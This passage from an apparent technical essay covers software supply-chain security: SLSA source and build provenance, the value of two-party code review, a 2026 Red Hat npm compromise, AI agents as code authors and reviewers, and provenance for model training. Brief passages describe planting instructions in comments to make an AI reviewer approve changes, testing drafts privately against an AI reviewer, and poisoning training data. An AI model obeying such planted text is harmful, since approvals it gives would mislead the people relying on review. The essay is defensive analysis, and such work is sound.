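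Approval is also valid only in one context, such as a particular branch of a particular repository. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a project into her own repository, have a friend approve a malicious change there, and then offer it to the original project as code that two people had already reviewed. The original project doesn't trust the friend, so its own people have to review the change. Routine automatic merges, such as creating a release branch from the main one, don't need another review.

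Reviewers must also be able to see what they are approving. If a change adds an image with a malicious message hidden in it, a reviewer cannot find the message in a list of altered bytes, so the system should display the picture and its embedded data. An attacker can also put two commits in one proposal, one that adds malicious code and another that removes it. Most review tools show only the net difference, which looks clean. But after an ordinary merge, the malicious commit is part of the history that everyone downloads, and the attacker can get a victim to switch to it. One solution is to squash each proposal into a single new commit that contains only what the reviewers saw.

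The exception for trusted robots is harder to assess. SLSA lets an organization permanently exempt a trusted robot from a policy, including the two-party rule. Its examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to dependencies, and programs that copy code between repositories. Yet in its list of threats, SLSA recommends two-person review "even [for] changes authored by robots" and removing exceptions in general. It describes an attacker who submitted a malicious program named help.md to a project that exempted documentation files from review.

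The definition of a trusted robot partly resolves the conflict. An ordinary script with one engineer's password doesn't qualify, because that engineer can change what it does. SLSA suggests having the robot's code at Source level 4 and its build at Build level 3 as evidence that it can be trusted. Those levels protect the robot but not the material it handles, so a perfectly secure robot that updates dependencies and can merge on its own could still have brought one of the malicious TanStack versions into a protected branch.

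### Source verification summaries

Because every system has its own form of source provenance, few consumers will want to interpret it themselves. The source verification summary gives them the result in a standard form. For the commit that went into version 2.4.0 of the payment service, it might look like this, again with simplified names:

```
{
  "subject": [
    { "digest": { "gitCommit": "7be0...c3d9" },
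      "annotations": { "sourceRefs": ["refs/heads/main"] } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "verification-summary-v1",
  "predicate": {
    "verifier": { "id": "example-source-verifier" },
    "resourceUri": "example-co/payments",
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": [
      "SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3",
      "ORG_SOURCE_SECOND_APPROVAL"
    ]
  }
}
```

The same commit hash appears among the resolved dependencies in the build provenance. A verifier can start with the package's hash, find the commit in the provenance, and use the commit to look up the summary.

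Checking a summary works much like checking build provenance, except that the verifier's list of trusted signers contains source control systems instead of builders. The verifier compares the commit, result, repository, branch and levels with the values it expects. SLSA notes that expectations are set for a branch, but a summary describes a revision. The company may expect level 3 on its main branch and nothing on an experimental one, so the verifier needs to know which branch a revision came from. However, the field that lists the branches is recommended but not required, and the list may be incomplete.

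The entry beginning with "ORG_SOURCE_" is a property whose meaning the organization defines. In this example it also makes up for a gap in the specification. SLSA requires the summary to include one of four values, from SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_0 to SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3, but provides no value for level 4, even though the same document defines that level. This looks like an oversight, but a system that follows the text literally has no standard way to report that a revision passed two-party review. It can report level 3 and add an organization-defined property, which consumers will understand only if the organization has explained it.

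### Joining the evidence at deployment

Google had linked source and build evidence internally before SLSA existed. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a check that determines whether a program may run on Borg, the system that schedules work across Google's data centres. The check is mainly meant to stop an employee, or someone with a stolen employee account, from reaching user data by running code that nobody else has seen.

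Most of Google's code is in one repository, where at least one engineer other than the author has to approve each change. An isolated build system then compiles the code and signs its provenance. When somebody asks Borg to start the program, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy of the service it will run as. If it complies, the controller issues the certificate the program needs to identify itself to other services. If not, Borg does not start it, even when the person asking has permission to deploy.

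By default, a policy has three requirements. Google must be able to trace the program to human-readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The build must have used code from a specified location in the repository. Any settings supplied at deployment must have gone through the same review as code, since a changed setting can do as much damage as a changed program. The policy is also code, so changing it requires a review.

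The policy treats the code's location as evidence that it was reviewed. Google says that submitting code to the repository "generally implies" that someone has reviewed it. This inference is reasonable when a single repository enforces review on nearly everything, but it would fail if the specified location included branches that anyone could push to. It is also weaker for external code, because Google often doesn't have the same review controls for every change to that code.

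Engineers can override the check in an emergency by giving a written justification. The system then logs a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies both the service's owners and the central security team. A separate process checks at least once a day for programs that no longer meet their policy, including those that started under an override. Services without access to sensitive data can have looser policies. Google makes an exception for the iterative development of machine learning code, where review before every run is impractical, and says only that it uses "alternative controls" there. The document gives no figures on overrides or attacks stopped, so it is better evidence that a large company can operate such a system than of how many attacks the system prevents.

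### The Red Hat compromise

On 1 June 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of Red Hat packages. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, counts at least 32 affected packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week. Installing one ran a program that stole credentials. In *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), Red Hat attributes the attack to a compromised GitHub account and says that no customer needed to take action. Red Hat uses the packages in the web interface of its cloud console, and it released no new version of the console while the malicious packages were available.

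BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains how the attacker got past the controls. The main branch accepted changes only through reviewed proposals, so the stolen account couldn't push a malicious release there. Instead, the attacker created new branches with names such as "oidc-61fff775". Each contained a small workflow that ran on a push to any branch, requested an identity token and published the packages to npm. The nine branches BoostSecurity recovered had existed for 1 to 73 seconds. No reviewer had a chance to see them, and the protection on the main branch worked throughout.

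npm accepted the packages because of what its trusted publishing feature compares. A project registers its organization, its repository and the filename of its release workflow, and npm checks the identity token against those. It doesn't check the branch or the contents of the workflow. The attacker only had to give the false workflow the same filename as the real one. A project can close this gap by requiring a GitHub environment, a named set of deployment rules that can limit publishing to certain branches, but this is optional. BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat's projects had not required one, since publishing from arbitrary branches succeeded, but it has not seen their settings. PyPI uses the same model.

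The provenance was valid and accurate. For one of the packages, it gives the correct Red Hat repository, the workflow's filename and the throwaway branch, and that record is still in Sigstore's public log. A consumer who checked only for valid provenance from the right repository would have accepted the package, but also requiring the main branch would have led them to reject it. SLSA already recommends this check, either by comparing the branch name or by confirming that the revision is reachable from the expected branch. The second method would have worked here because Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) describes the commits as orphans, meaning they had no connection to the project's earlier history. Stricter isolation between builds would not have helped, because the build ran the attacker's own workflow.

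Unprotected branches remained a danger after the packages were removed from npm. Later that day the attacker used the same account to push files onto Red Hat developers' ordinary working branches. A developer who opened one of these branches in a common code editor, or started a coding agent there, could run the malicious program without installing any package. BoostSecurity saw activity from the account over about nine and a half hours.

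SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), written the month before about the TanStack attack, recommends a policy that requires source attestations as well as build provenance. Such a policy would have stopped the Red Hat packages, because a commit on a throwaway branch could not have had a summary for a protected branch. It would also help against an attacker who turns off protection on the main branch, provided the source control system reported the lapse and the verifier checked for it. A check of the branch name alone would miss that attack. The TanStack packages would have passed all these checks, because their malicious code came from the build cache, not the source.

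## Whether every change needs a second reviewer

SLSA's Source track requires two-party review only at level 4, its highest level. The project had put the rule off earlier because, as SLSA (2025) acknowledged in an April update, it is "a controversial topic" in the SLSA community. Level 4 applies the rule to every change, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or alters the code that checks passwords, so an organization has to decide whether the small changes are worth a second person's time.

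### The case for reviewing everything

If a company doesn't require a second reviewer for every change, any one engineer can change what its servers run, and so can anyone who steals that engineer's password. Requiring review for every change takes this power away from all accounts, so the company doesn't have to guess which employee will turn against it or have their laptop hacked.

Requiring a second reviewer also discourages people from attempting malicious changes. SLSA's draft specification called two-person review an industry best practice for "catching mistakes and deterring bad behavior". The reviewer doesn't have to be especially good for this to work, because an employee who plants a backdoor has to show it to a colleague under her own name, and the record of who wrote it lasts as long as the repository does. An outsider with a stolen account risks much less, since the name on the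 record belongs to someone else.

The argument about exemptions is probably the most important, because attackers can choose to make the kinds of changes that are exempt. Even if only 2% of a company's changes are exempt, all of the attacks on it could be among them. If a project exempts documentation, an attacker can disguise a program as documentation. If it protects only the main branch, an attacker can publish from another branch, as the Red Hat attacker did.

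Teams are especially tempted to exempt automation from review because nobody wants to approve the same routine update every night. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* describes a feature that lets chosen accounts and tokens bypass a project's approval rules for jobs such as automatic version updates. However, anyone who steals one of those tokens can bypass the rules too.

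### What universal review costs

If every change needs a second reviewer, each one has to wait until a colleague stops her own work to read it. Coding agents have made the wait longer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now spend more time reviewing code than writing it, and that human reviewers are falling behind the agents' output.

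Requiring a second reviewer slows research more, because researchers run many short experiments and throw most of the code away. Anthropic argued in 2023 for two-party control over all the systems involved in developing frontier models, but a strict version would be slow. In an online discussion of Anthropic's security commitments, someone asked for an example of a measure that would hurt research. An AI safety researcher, who wanted a higher security bar for some models, gave the example of having a randomly chosen person inspect in detail all the code and commands run by anyone who wanted to do something non-basic with the weights. The questioner agreed that this would greatly reduce efficiency.

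Requiring a randomly selected second reviewer to inspect every command in detail would help against theft of the weights as well as tampering. Random selection stops an insider from choosing a friend as her reviewer, and the requirement for detail stops the reviewer from skimming. Both also make review slow, because someone unfamiliar with an experiment needs much longer than a teammate to understand a command. A researcher who spends an afternoon trying things out would take up most of a colleague's afternoon too.

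A less demanding form of review may not be worth much. Approving a change takes one click whether or not the reviewer has read it, and the source control system records the same approval either way. Someone who approves forty trivial changes a week can easily fall into the habit of approving changes without reading them, and might then miss one that matters.

Many projects have no second person to review changes. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a closed meeting of 12 practitioners from nine companies. When one of them suggested multi-party review as a defence against malicious changes, the obstacle that came up was that most open-source packages have only one or two active maintainers.

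Such a project could recruit another maintainer, but the recruit could be an attacker. Rahman and colleagues recount how an attacker slowly became a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a file compression library included in Linux distributions such as Debian and Red Hat, and then used that position to build a backdoor bit by bit. Another developer found the backdoor by accident in March 2024, before it had spread widely.

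A two-party rule would have required someone else to approve every change the XZ attacker made. That might have stopped the attack, depending on how closely the other person read the code. But the attacker's own approval would also have counted towards other people's changes. A lone maintainer who takes on a volunteer to satisfy the rule cannot reliably tell a helpful stranger from an attacker who is patiently building trust.

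### What reviewers catch

Most of the evidence is about accidental flaws, which are easier to study than sabotage. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven vulnerabilities of well-known types. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities tended to report more false ones.

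A larger body of evidence comes from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, which requires review of every change. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, searched 404,878 reviews for comments that pointed out a security flaw and found 516 in which the code's author then acknowledged or fixed it. They also traced 239 security flaws discovered later back to 374 reviews in which the flaws had gone unnoticed. They then compared the two groups of reviews.

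| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to check that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

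These figures can't be combined to show that reviewers catch 58% of security flaws, because the researchers collected the two groups in different ways and nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered. Comparing the rows is more informative. Reviewers did well when a few lines of code were enough to show the problem, but badly when they had to run the program or understand how distant parts of it fit together. A missing permission check is easy to overlook and would be useful to an attacker.

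The study also found that reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when a change touched more directories and when they had done more reviews in the past. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, but this result concerns adding more reviewers to a change that already had one, so it doesn't show that the first reviewer is useless. It is still unclear whether extra reviewers help, because an earlier analysis of reviews in Chromium, the related browser project, found initial evidence that having more than two did.

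Part of the problem is that reviewers usually aren't looking for security issues. In that earlier analysis, only about 1% of reviewers' comments dealt with security. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), which draws on 10 interviews and 182 survey responses, similarly reports that most developers did not immediately mention security when describing what they look for.

A simple request may help reviewers catch more vulnerabilities. Braz and Aeberhard (2022), in *Less is More*, ran an online experiment with 150 participants and found that asking people to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in the code, gave no significant further benefit. The participants had just received the request, however, and the effect would probably fade if the same reminder appeared on every change. At Source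 level 4, SLSA recommends but does not require that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, so an organization could reach the top level with reviewers who comment only on naming and layout.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to catch, because the author is trying to get past the reviewer. The best-known test is the 2021 "hypocrite commits" study, the source of the flawed Linux patches that Google cited when it introduced SLSA. Reviewers caught most of them, but a handful of patches is too few to give a usable success rate. The patches also came from people with no standing in the project, unlike the XZ attacker, who had spent a long time acquiring it.

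The practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues met knew of no good way to detect malicious changes, and considered human review necessary but error-prone. They pointed out that a change can look harmless by itself and do harm only in combination with another. An attacker who splits a backdoor into pieces gives each reviewer less to notice, but also has to get more changes approved.

### A model of one attacker

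A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. Let f be the share of changes that a second person reviews, p the probability that an honest reviewer rejects a malicious change, and q the probability that the reviewer is compromised, meaning either an accomplice or an account that the attacker controls. A malicious change fails only if somebody reviews it, the reviewer is honest, and the reviewer rejects it. It therefore passes with probability

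1 − f p (1 − q)

Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.05. Both values are made up, since none of the studies above measured either one. If the company reviews every change, the change passes with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.95, or 43%. If it reviews one change in five at random, the probability is 89%. An attack that needs three changes succeeds only if all three pass, so its probability of success is the single-change probability cubed.

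| What the attacker needs | Company reviews everything (f = 1) | Company reviews one in five (f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| One change, with one try | 43% | 89% |
| Three changes, with one try each | 8% | 70% |
| One change, with up to three tries | 81% | Over 99% |
| Three changes, with up to three tries each | 54% | Over 99% |

The second row probably overstates the benefit of universal review, because it assumes that the three reviews are independent. If the attacker's method is one that an honest reviewer either always recognizes or never does, review catches all three changes or none, and universal review lets all three through 43% of the time instead of 8%. Sending each change to a different reviewer helps only if those reviewers tend to miss different things.

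Retries matter even more. The last two rows assume that a rejected attacker can disguise the change differently and try again without anyone becoming suspicious. This is plausible because rejected changes usually look like mistakes, particularly for a patient outsider with several accounts. If the first rejection leads someone to investigate the author, the attacker gets only one try and the top two rows apply. A company may gain more from following up odd rejections than from recruiting better reviewers.

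The formula also assumes that changes are chosen for review at random, although an attacker may know which changes skip review. If she can use one of those, f is zero for her and the change always passes. If she has to alter a file that always gets a review, f is 1, even if the company reviews only a fifth of its changes overall. The formula should therefore use the chance that somebody will review the change this attacker needs to make, which can differ widely from the overall share of reviewed changes.

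Finally, p may depend on f. Suppose that reviewing every change tires reviewers and halves p to 0.3. An attack on a sensitive file then passes about 72% of the time. If the company reviewed only its sensitive files, with full attention, the same attack would pass 43% of the time. But an attacker who could do equal damage through an unreviewed file would succeed every time. Whether universal review is worthwhile depends heavily on how well the company can identify harmless files.

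### Reviewing less than everything

A company that reviews by risk might require a second person for changes to build scripts, login code and deployment settings, and let other changes through without one. The Chromium OS results give some support for saving reviewers' attention for difficult code. In most programs, though, all the code runs with the same permissions, so a backdoor in a date-formatting file works as well as one in the login code. Sorting changes by risk is safer when a technical barrier limits what the low-risk code can reach, such as running it on separate machines without access to customer data. Changes to the list of sensitive files also need a second person's approval, because an attacker could otherwise remove a file from the list and then edit it without review.

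Reviewing changes after they are merged removes the delay. An engineer merges her change straight away, and a colleague reads it within, say, a day. Much of the deterrent remains, because an employee who wants to hide a backdoor still has to expect that someone will read the code. But this approach fails against fast attacks such as the malicious LiteLLM release, which did its damage in about two hours. To guard against these, the company would have to hold back each release until the reviews were finished and make sure that merging didn't automatically run the new code somewhere with valuable credentials.

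Another option is to require review only when code moves into production. SLSA gave the example of a large company using the framework to require two-person review of "every production change", and Google's exception for machine learning code in development is similar. This option seems to suit research best, because people can experiment freely and most of what they write never reaches production.

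Delaying review until a checkpoint before production has two weaknesses. The first is that weeks of work arrive for review at once. Paul and colleagues found that human reviewers miss more when a change is spread across more directories, and Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers also miss more as changes grow longer. The second is that unreviewed code may already have been used in experiments. Approving the final version of a training script does not verify a model trained by an earlier, unreviewed version. The developer then has to retrain the model from reviewed code or accept the uncertainty. And if the research machines hold credentials for production systems, unreviewed code can reach production without passing the checkpoint.

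Automated checks take the least effort and can run on every change at any hour. A project can use them to run tests, scan for known vulnerabilities and refuse binary files, which people can't easily read. They may be the only realistic choice for a project with one maintainer. However, an attacker can usually run the same tools herself and revise her change until they raise no warnings. She may also be able to edit the checks, so changes to them need a second person's approval even in a project that otherwise relies on automation.

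The case for reviewing every change looks stronger for code that runs in production, builds releases or handles credentials, to the extent that an attacker could do the same damage from almost any file. For exploratory research, it is defensible to require review only before code moves to production, as long as the research systems are properly separated. Lone maintainers cannot honestly meet a requirement for a second reviewer, and would do better to rely on signed provenance and automated checks than to give approval rights to someone they barely know.

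### Changes that AI agents write

Suppose an engineer at the payment company asks a coding agent to add a refund feature. The agent proposes the change from its own account, and the engineer approves it. This is the same loophole as with any robot account, since only one human has taken part.

GitHub and GitLab both try to prevent people from providing a required approval for changes they asked an AI agent to make. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that when a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who set Copilot to work doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve. GitLab's *Composite Identity* requires GitLab's own developers to record the human as the author of a merge request (GitLab's term for a proposed change), even when the request comes through the agent's service account. GitLab's ban on approving one's own work then applies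 to that person.

Both platforms in effect treat the person who prompted the agent as the author. This is right for guarding against unilateral power, because that person decides what the agent works on and can steer the result. It works less well for catching mistakes. People have normally read the changes they write themselves, but someone who prompted an agent may not have read any of the code, so a single approval can mean that only one person has looked at it, perhaps briefly.

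SLSA's wording is stricter, at least on one reading. Because a trusted person is a human, a change that an agent uploads from its own account needs two human reviewers. The prompter could be one of them if she reviews the code. If the organization treats her as the uploader instead, one other reviewer is enough. SLSA does not specify which reading is correct. The safer policy is to require two humans to read any change an agent wrote, whoever prompted it.

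A policy like that depends on knowing which changes agents wrote. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes the Linux kernel's approach, where contributors add an "Assisted-by" line that names the agent and the model. The kernel's rules forbid agents from adding the sign-off line, which contributors use to take responsibility for a patch. Attested Delivery contrasts this with a tool that added Copilot as a co-author to commits even when the user had turned AI off. Both kinds of label depend on honest people and correct software. An engineer who pastes an agent's code into her own commit can leave the label out.

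An organization might try to exempt its coding agent from review by designating it a trusted robot. An outside vendor's agent could arguably meet part of the definition, because no single employee can alter its identity or code. But an agent's behavior depends on its instructions as much as its code, and one employee can write those instructions. A trusted robot must also operate only in defined contexts, as Dependabot does, whereas a general coding agent will attempt nearly any task someone describes.

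A narrower agent might qualify, but it would need a single task, a fixed prompt approved by two people, and permission to change only certain files. It would still read text from issues, web pages and other people's code, where an attacker can plant instructions. Dependabot can propose malicious updates too, but text in a bug report can't change its task. A permanent exemption for a coding agent seems hard to justify while planted instructions could change what it does.

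The risk begins before anyone merges the agent's change, because build systems often run proposed code to test it. By default, GitHub treats its coding agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so a human must approve automated workflows before they run on the agent's changes. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators waive this approval, and warns that workflows may have access to tokens and secrets. The waiver makes the agent faster because it can see test results without waiting for anyone. The TanStack attack started from a workflow that ran outsiders' code automatically, so a project should check what its workflows can access before turning the setting on.

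### AI agents as reviewers

Software that reviews code might make universal review practical if reviewers' time is the main obstacle. Measurements of how well this works have changed quickly. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) gave Copilot samples of code with known vulnerabilities. It often missed serious ones, including SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field, and most of its comments were about style and spelling.

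*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) is one of two benchmarks from late 2026 that use real bugs from open-source projects. It tested nine AI systems on reviewing 174 changes that had each introduced a known defect. The best system found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged the tool by the quality of its comments would have badly overestimated how many defects it would find.

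Yang and colleagues got much higher figures from 1,000 changes across 98 open-source projects. Their AI reviewers could explore a copy of the repository and were not told that the change contained a bug. The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug within its first five comments 71.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2.97 and in just under ten minutes. A model from the same family released five months earlier reached 47.7%.

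The gap between the two benchmarks comes largely from the age of the models. GPT-5 mini, the only model in both, found 33.7% of the defects that Pereira and colleagues used and 33.4% of the closest equivalent in the other benchmark, the bugs that people had discovered only after merging. Models newer than Opus 5 have come out, so even 71.9% may be lower than what is now possible.

Yang and colleagues also say that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, but this figure follows from how they built the benchmark rather than from a measurement. About half the bugs came from reviewers' comments and half from later fixes. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs from later fixes, all of which had got past whatever review the project did at the time. This is good evidence that an AI reviewer can add something to human review.

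The results were worse on code from inside a company, with performance falling by as much as 25.5% on 800 changes from two very large private repositories. One reason is that the bug was visible in the changed lines themselves in only 22.8% of these cases, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The AI reviewers had the same trouble with context as the human reviewers of Chromium OS.

Neither benchmark tests sabotage. An AI reviewer that finds honest mistakes may still miss a flaw designed to look innocent, and Yang and colleagues found that some agents were misled by descriptions and code comments that nobody had written to deceive them. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence on security. It describes PRGuard, an AI system that reviews proposed changes for vulnerabilities. Its developers ran it on past changes to production software and confirmed twelve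 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five repositories, with a working demonstration of each vulnerability.

An AI reviewer shouldn't automatically count as the second party. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human reviewers with agents, but it also lists counter-arguments. A model may silently approve a change when a human would have admitted to being unsure. A model that reviews code written by a model from the same family may share the blind spots that produced the flaw. An attacker can also put text in a comment or a variable name that instructs the reviewer to approve. The paper suggests using a specialized security model for the final approval, which should help with shared blind spots, but it concedes that nobody has fully solved the problem of planted instructions.

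An attacker who has access to the same AI reviewer can also submit drafts to it privately until one passes. Nobody at the target company sees the rejections, so she can try as often as she likes without arousing suspicion. These trials would be less reliable if the company's reviewer relied on private repository context or unpublished instructions, though an insider would probably have both.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, objects that a language model's review can be evidence about the code but cannot establish that somebody independent within the organization agreed to the change. Starting the reviewing model without the conversation in which the code was written may reduce its bias towards approving, but the same engineer may still control both the author and the reviewer.

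According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), however, administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they would a human's. If a repository requires only one approval, turning the feature on allows a human-written change to reach the main branch without a second human seeing it. The repository would then no longer meet SLSA's two-party rule, however good the review is.

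Administrators can also limit Copilot's approvals to particular file paths, which suggests a more sensible use, reviewing changes that would otherwise have no reviewer. A company that reviews by risk currently lets its low-risk changes through unread, and a lone maintainer has nobody to ask. For both, a reviewer that costs a few dollars and finds most ordinary bugs is a clear improvement. Pereira and colleagues advise that agents should assist human reviewers and not decide what gets merged. Their advice rests partly on low detection rates, and the best of the newer models have weakened that part of the argument, but better detection doesn't prevent one engineer from controlling both sides of the review.

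## Recording how a model was trained

Code review shows who approved a piece of training code, but not which model the code produced or which data went into that model. Developers can record the model and its data in the same build provenance format that ordinary packages use. Google proposed this in October 2023, arguing that SLSA needs no special extension for machine learning because training counts as a build. It also acknowledged that SLSA still needed better ways to describe datasets and pretrained models.

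### Mapping a training run onto a provenance record

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a developer should record about a training run: data, code, software, settings, hardware and details of the run itself, such as its start time and a checksum of its logs. Most of these have an obvious place in SLSA's format.

| Fact about the run | Place in the provenance | What can go wrong |
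|---|---|---|
| Training code | Resolved dependency, with the commit | Edits that nobody committed do not appear |
| Datasets | Resolved dependencies, each with a hash | A name without a hash does not fix the contents |
| Parent model | Resolved dependency, with a hash | The hash reveals nothing about the parent's own data |
| Settings, such as batch size | External parameters, or a file in the repository | Verifiers may not know which values are acceptable |
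| Random seeds | External parameters | Nobody can repeat the run without them |
| Software | Resolved dependency, with the hash of the packaged system and libraries | Code that the run downloads later is missing |
| Hardware | Internal parameters, if the platform chooses it | Results can differ between types of chip |
| Output checkpoint | Subject, with a hash | Later conversions have different hashes |

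Random seeds are the starting values for the generators that set a model's initial weights and shuffle its data. Tan and colleagues suggest recording only a hash of the seeds and settings, which would let a developer keep them private and still prove later what they were. But a plain hash gives little privacy when there are few possible values, because anyone can hash every likely one and compare the results with the recorded hash.

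Suppose a lab pretrains a language model called Harbor, and the payment company fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions about refunds. Without the fields that identify the format, the lab's record might look like this:

```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "harbor-7b.safetensors",
      "digest": { "sha256": "51be...08d2" } }
  ],
  "buildDefinition": {
    "buildType": "example-training-job-v1",
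    "externalParameters": {
      "repository": "example-lab/pretraining",
      "config": "harbor-7b.yml",
      "seed": 1234
    },
    "internalParameters": { "accelerators": "512 GPUs" },
    "resolvedDependencies": [
      { "name": "example-lab/pretraining",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "a41c...77e0" } },
      { "name": "web-pages-v9",
        "digest": { "sha256": "0c62...d5f8" } },
      { "name": "forum-posts-v4",
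        "digest": { "sha256": "e3d9...1f6a" } },
      { "name": "training-software",
        "digest": { "sha256": "94b7...2ec0" } }
    ]
  },
  "runDetails": { "builder": { "id": "example-lab-trainer" } }
}
```

The payment company's record lists Harbor among its inputs:

```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "refund-helper.safetensors",
      "digest": { "sha256": "b8f0...6c13" } }
  ],
  "buildDefinition": {
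    "buildType": "example-finetuning-job-v1",
    "externalParameters": {
      "repository": "example-co/refund-helper",
      "config": "finetune.yml",
      "seed": 7
    },
    "resolvedDependencies": [
      { "name": "example-co/refund-helper",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "2d9a...e415" } },
      { "name": "harbor-7b.safetensors",
        "digest": { "sha256": "51be...08d2" } },
      { "name": "support-chats-v2",
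        "digest": { "sha256": "70aa...9b3e" } }
    ]
  },
  "runDetails": { "builder": { "id": "example-co-trainer" } }
}
```

The hash beginning 51be joins the two records, since it is the output of one run and an input to the other.

### Tracing a poisoned dataset

Suppose a researcher discovers that someone planted several hundred malicious posts in forum-posts-v4. The lab and the company can then find the affected models:

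1. The lab searches its records for the dataset's hash, e3d9...1f6a, and finds the run that produced Harbor.
2. It takes Harbor's hash from the subject of that record and warns its customers.
3. The payment company searches its own records for Harbor's hash and finds the run that produced the refund model.
4. It looks for the refund model's hash on its servers, and also among the inputs of later runs, repeating the search for every new model it finds.

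The company could not have started this search alone, because its record does not list the forum posts. If the lab keeps its record private, its customers depend on the lab to warn them. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend GUAC, an open-source tool that gathers supply-chain records into one searchable graph. A talk at the scientific computing conference SciPy (2025) proposed combining signatures, model documentation and SLSA records so developers could find models trained on poisoned data before deploying them.

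The search identifies exposed models, but some of them may be unharmed. A run may have used only part of the dataset, and later fine-tuning may have weakened the planted posts' effect. The search can also miss models, such as a quantized copy of the refund model if nobody recorded the conversion.

### Recording the data itself

The same problem arises before training. If the lab had removed duplicates from the forum posts, the cleaned dataset would have a different hash from the original, and a search for the original would find nothing. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore recommend saving each transformed dataset separately, with its own provenance and a link to the data it came from. Machine learning engineers already call the history of these transformations lineage, and provenance adds signatures, hashes and details of the systems that ran them.

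How finely to record a dataset is still an open question. An address takes little space to store but does not show whether the dataset's contents have changed. A single hash of the whole dataset detects any change but does not show which example changed. A developer can also hash every example and combine the hashes in pairs, repeatedly, until one remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer prove that a particular example was in the dataset. For 200,000 examples, the proof needs only about 18 hashes. Building the tree takes more work, but developers can use it to check things the coarser records cannot show, such as whether a given person's medical notes went into a model.

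Even a whole-dataset hash requires some agreement on format, because the same examples in another order give a different hash. Chaudhuri and colleagues considered using Croissant, a standard way to describe datasets, to fix the format before hashing. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses a type of hash that doesn't depend on order and that software can update as examples arrive, which suits training runs that shuffle their data. Some data, such as search logs, grows continuously, so a developer has to take a snapshot before hashing it.

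An internal Google catalogue gives every version of a dataset or model its own identifier, which the company's loading libraries can use. As of 2024, the catalogue recorded where data came from but did not protect it from tampering, and Google was still investigating signatures for datasets. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and Maruseac, 2025) proposes that publishers of open models use Sigstore to sign their models and prove properties of their datasets.

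### Where training does not fit the build model

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe several ways training differs from an ordinary build. They say the higher Build levels are particularly hard to reach for models, but they do not match each obstacle to a level. The requirements in SLSA version 1.2 imply roughly the following matches.

| Obstacle | Build level it blocks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unscripted steps | 1 | No platform generates a record of them |
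| Inputs added during a run | 3 | Outside influence must appear in the record |
| Long jobs | 3 | They resume from files that other jobs may be able to change |
| Hardware that is hard to sandbox | 3 | The platform has to isolate each run |
| Weak dataset versioning | None | The list of dependencies is complete only on a best-effort basis |
| Results that differ between runs | None | No current level requires reproducible builds |

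An engineer might filter a dataset on her laptop, train a model on a company cluster, and then average two checkpoints on her laptop. The training step could reach level 2 by itself, but the finished model would not reach level 1, because no platform recorded the averaging. Scripting all the steps fixes this and mostly takes discipline, although researchers often don't know the next step until they see the results of the last one.

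Restarting a long run to correct a mistake can be very expensive, so many training libraries let people add data or code to a running job. Level 3 does not forbid this if the platform lists each addition among the external parameters. A verifier then has to decide which additions to accept, and probably could not have predicted them when setting the expected values.

Machines are also likely to fail during a long run, which then resumes from its latest checkpoint. If other jobs can write to the same storage, an attacker can replace that checkpoint with a corrupted one, much as the TanStack attacker planted files in a shared cache. Google's model signing library can sign every checkpoint, but Chaudhuri and colleagues left this off by default because the files are huge and signing can delay training.

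Hardware may be the hardest obstacle. Build platforms normally isolate jobs with techniques designed for ordinary processors, and these are harder to apply to the accelerators that train large models, such as GPUs. The person who starts a run must not control its provenance, so Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that developers would need shared training services that support accelerators. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype training service. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings, and the service trains the model and returns it with a signed record of the inputs and outputs. This is close to what level 2 requires.

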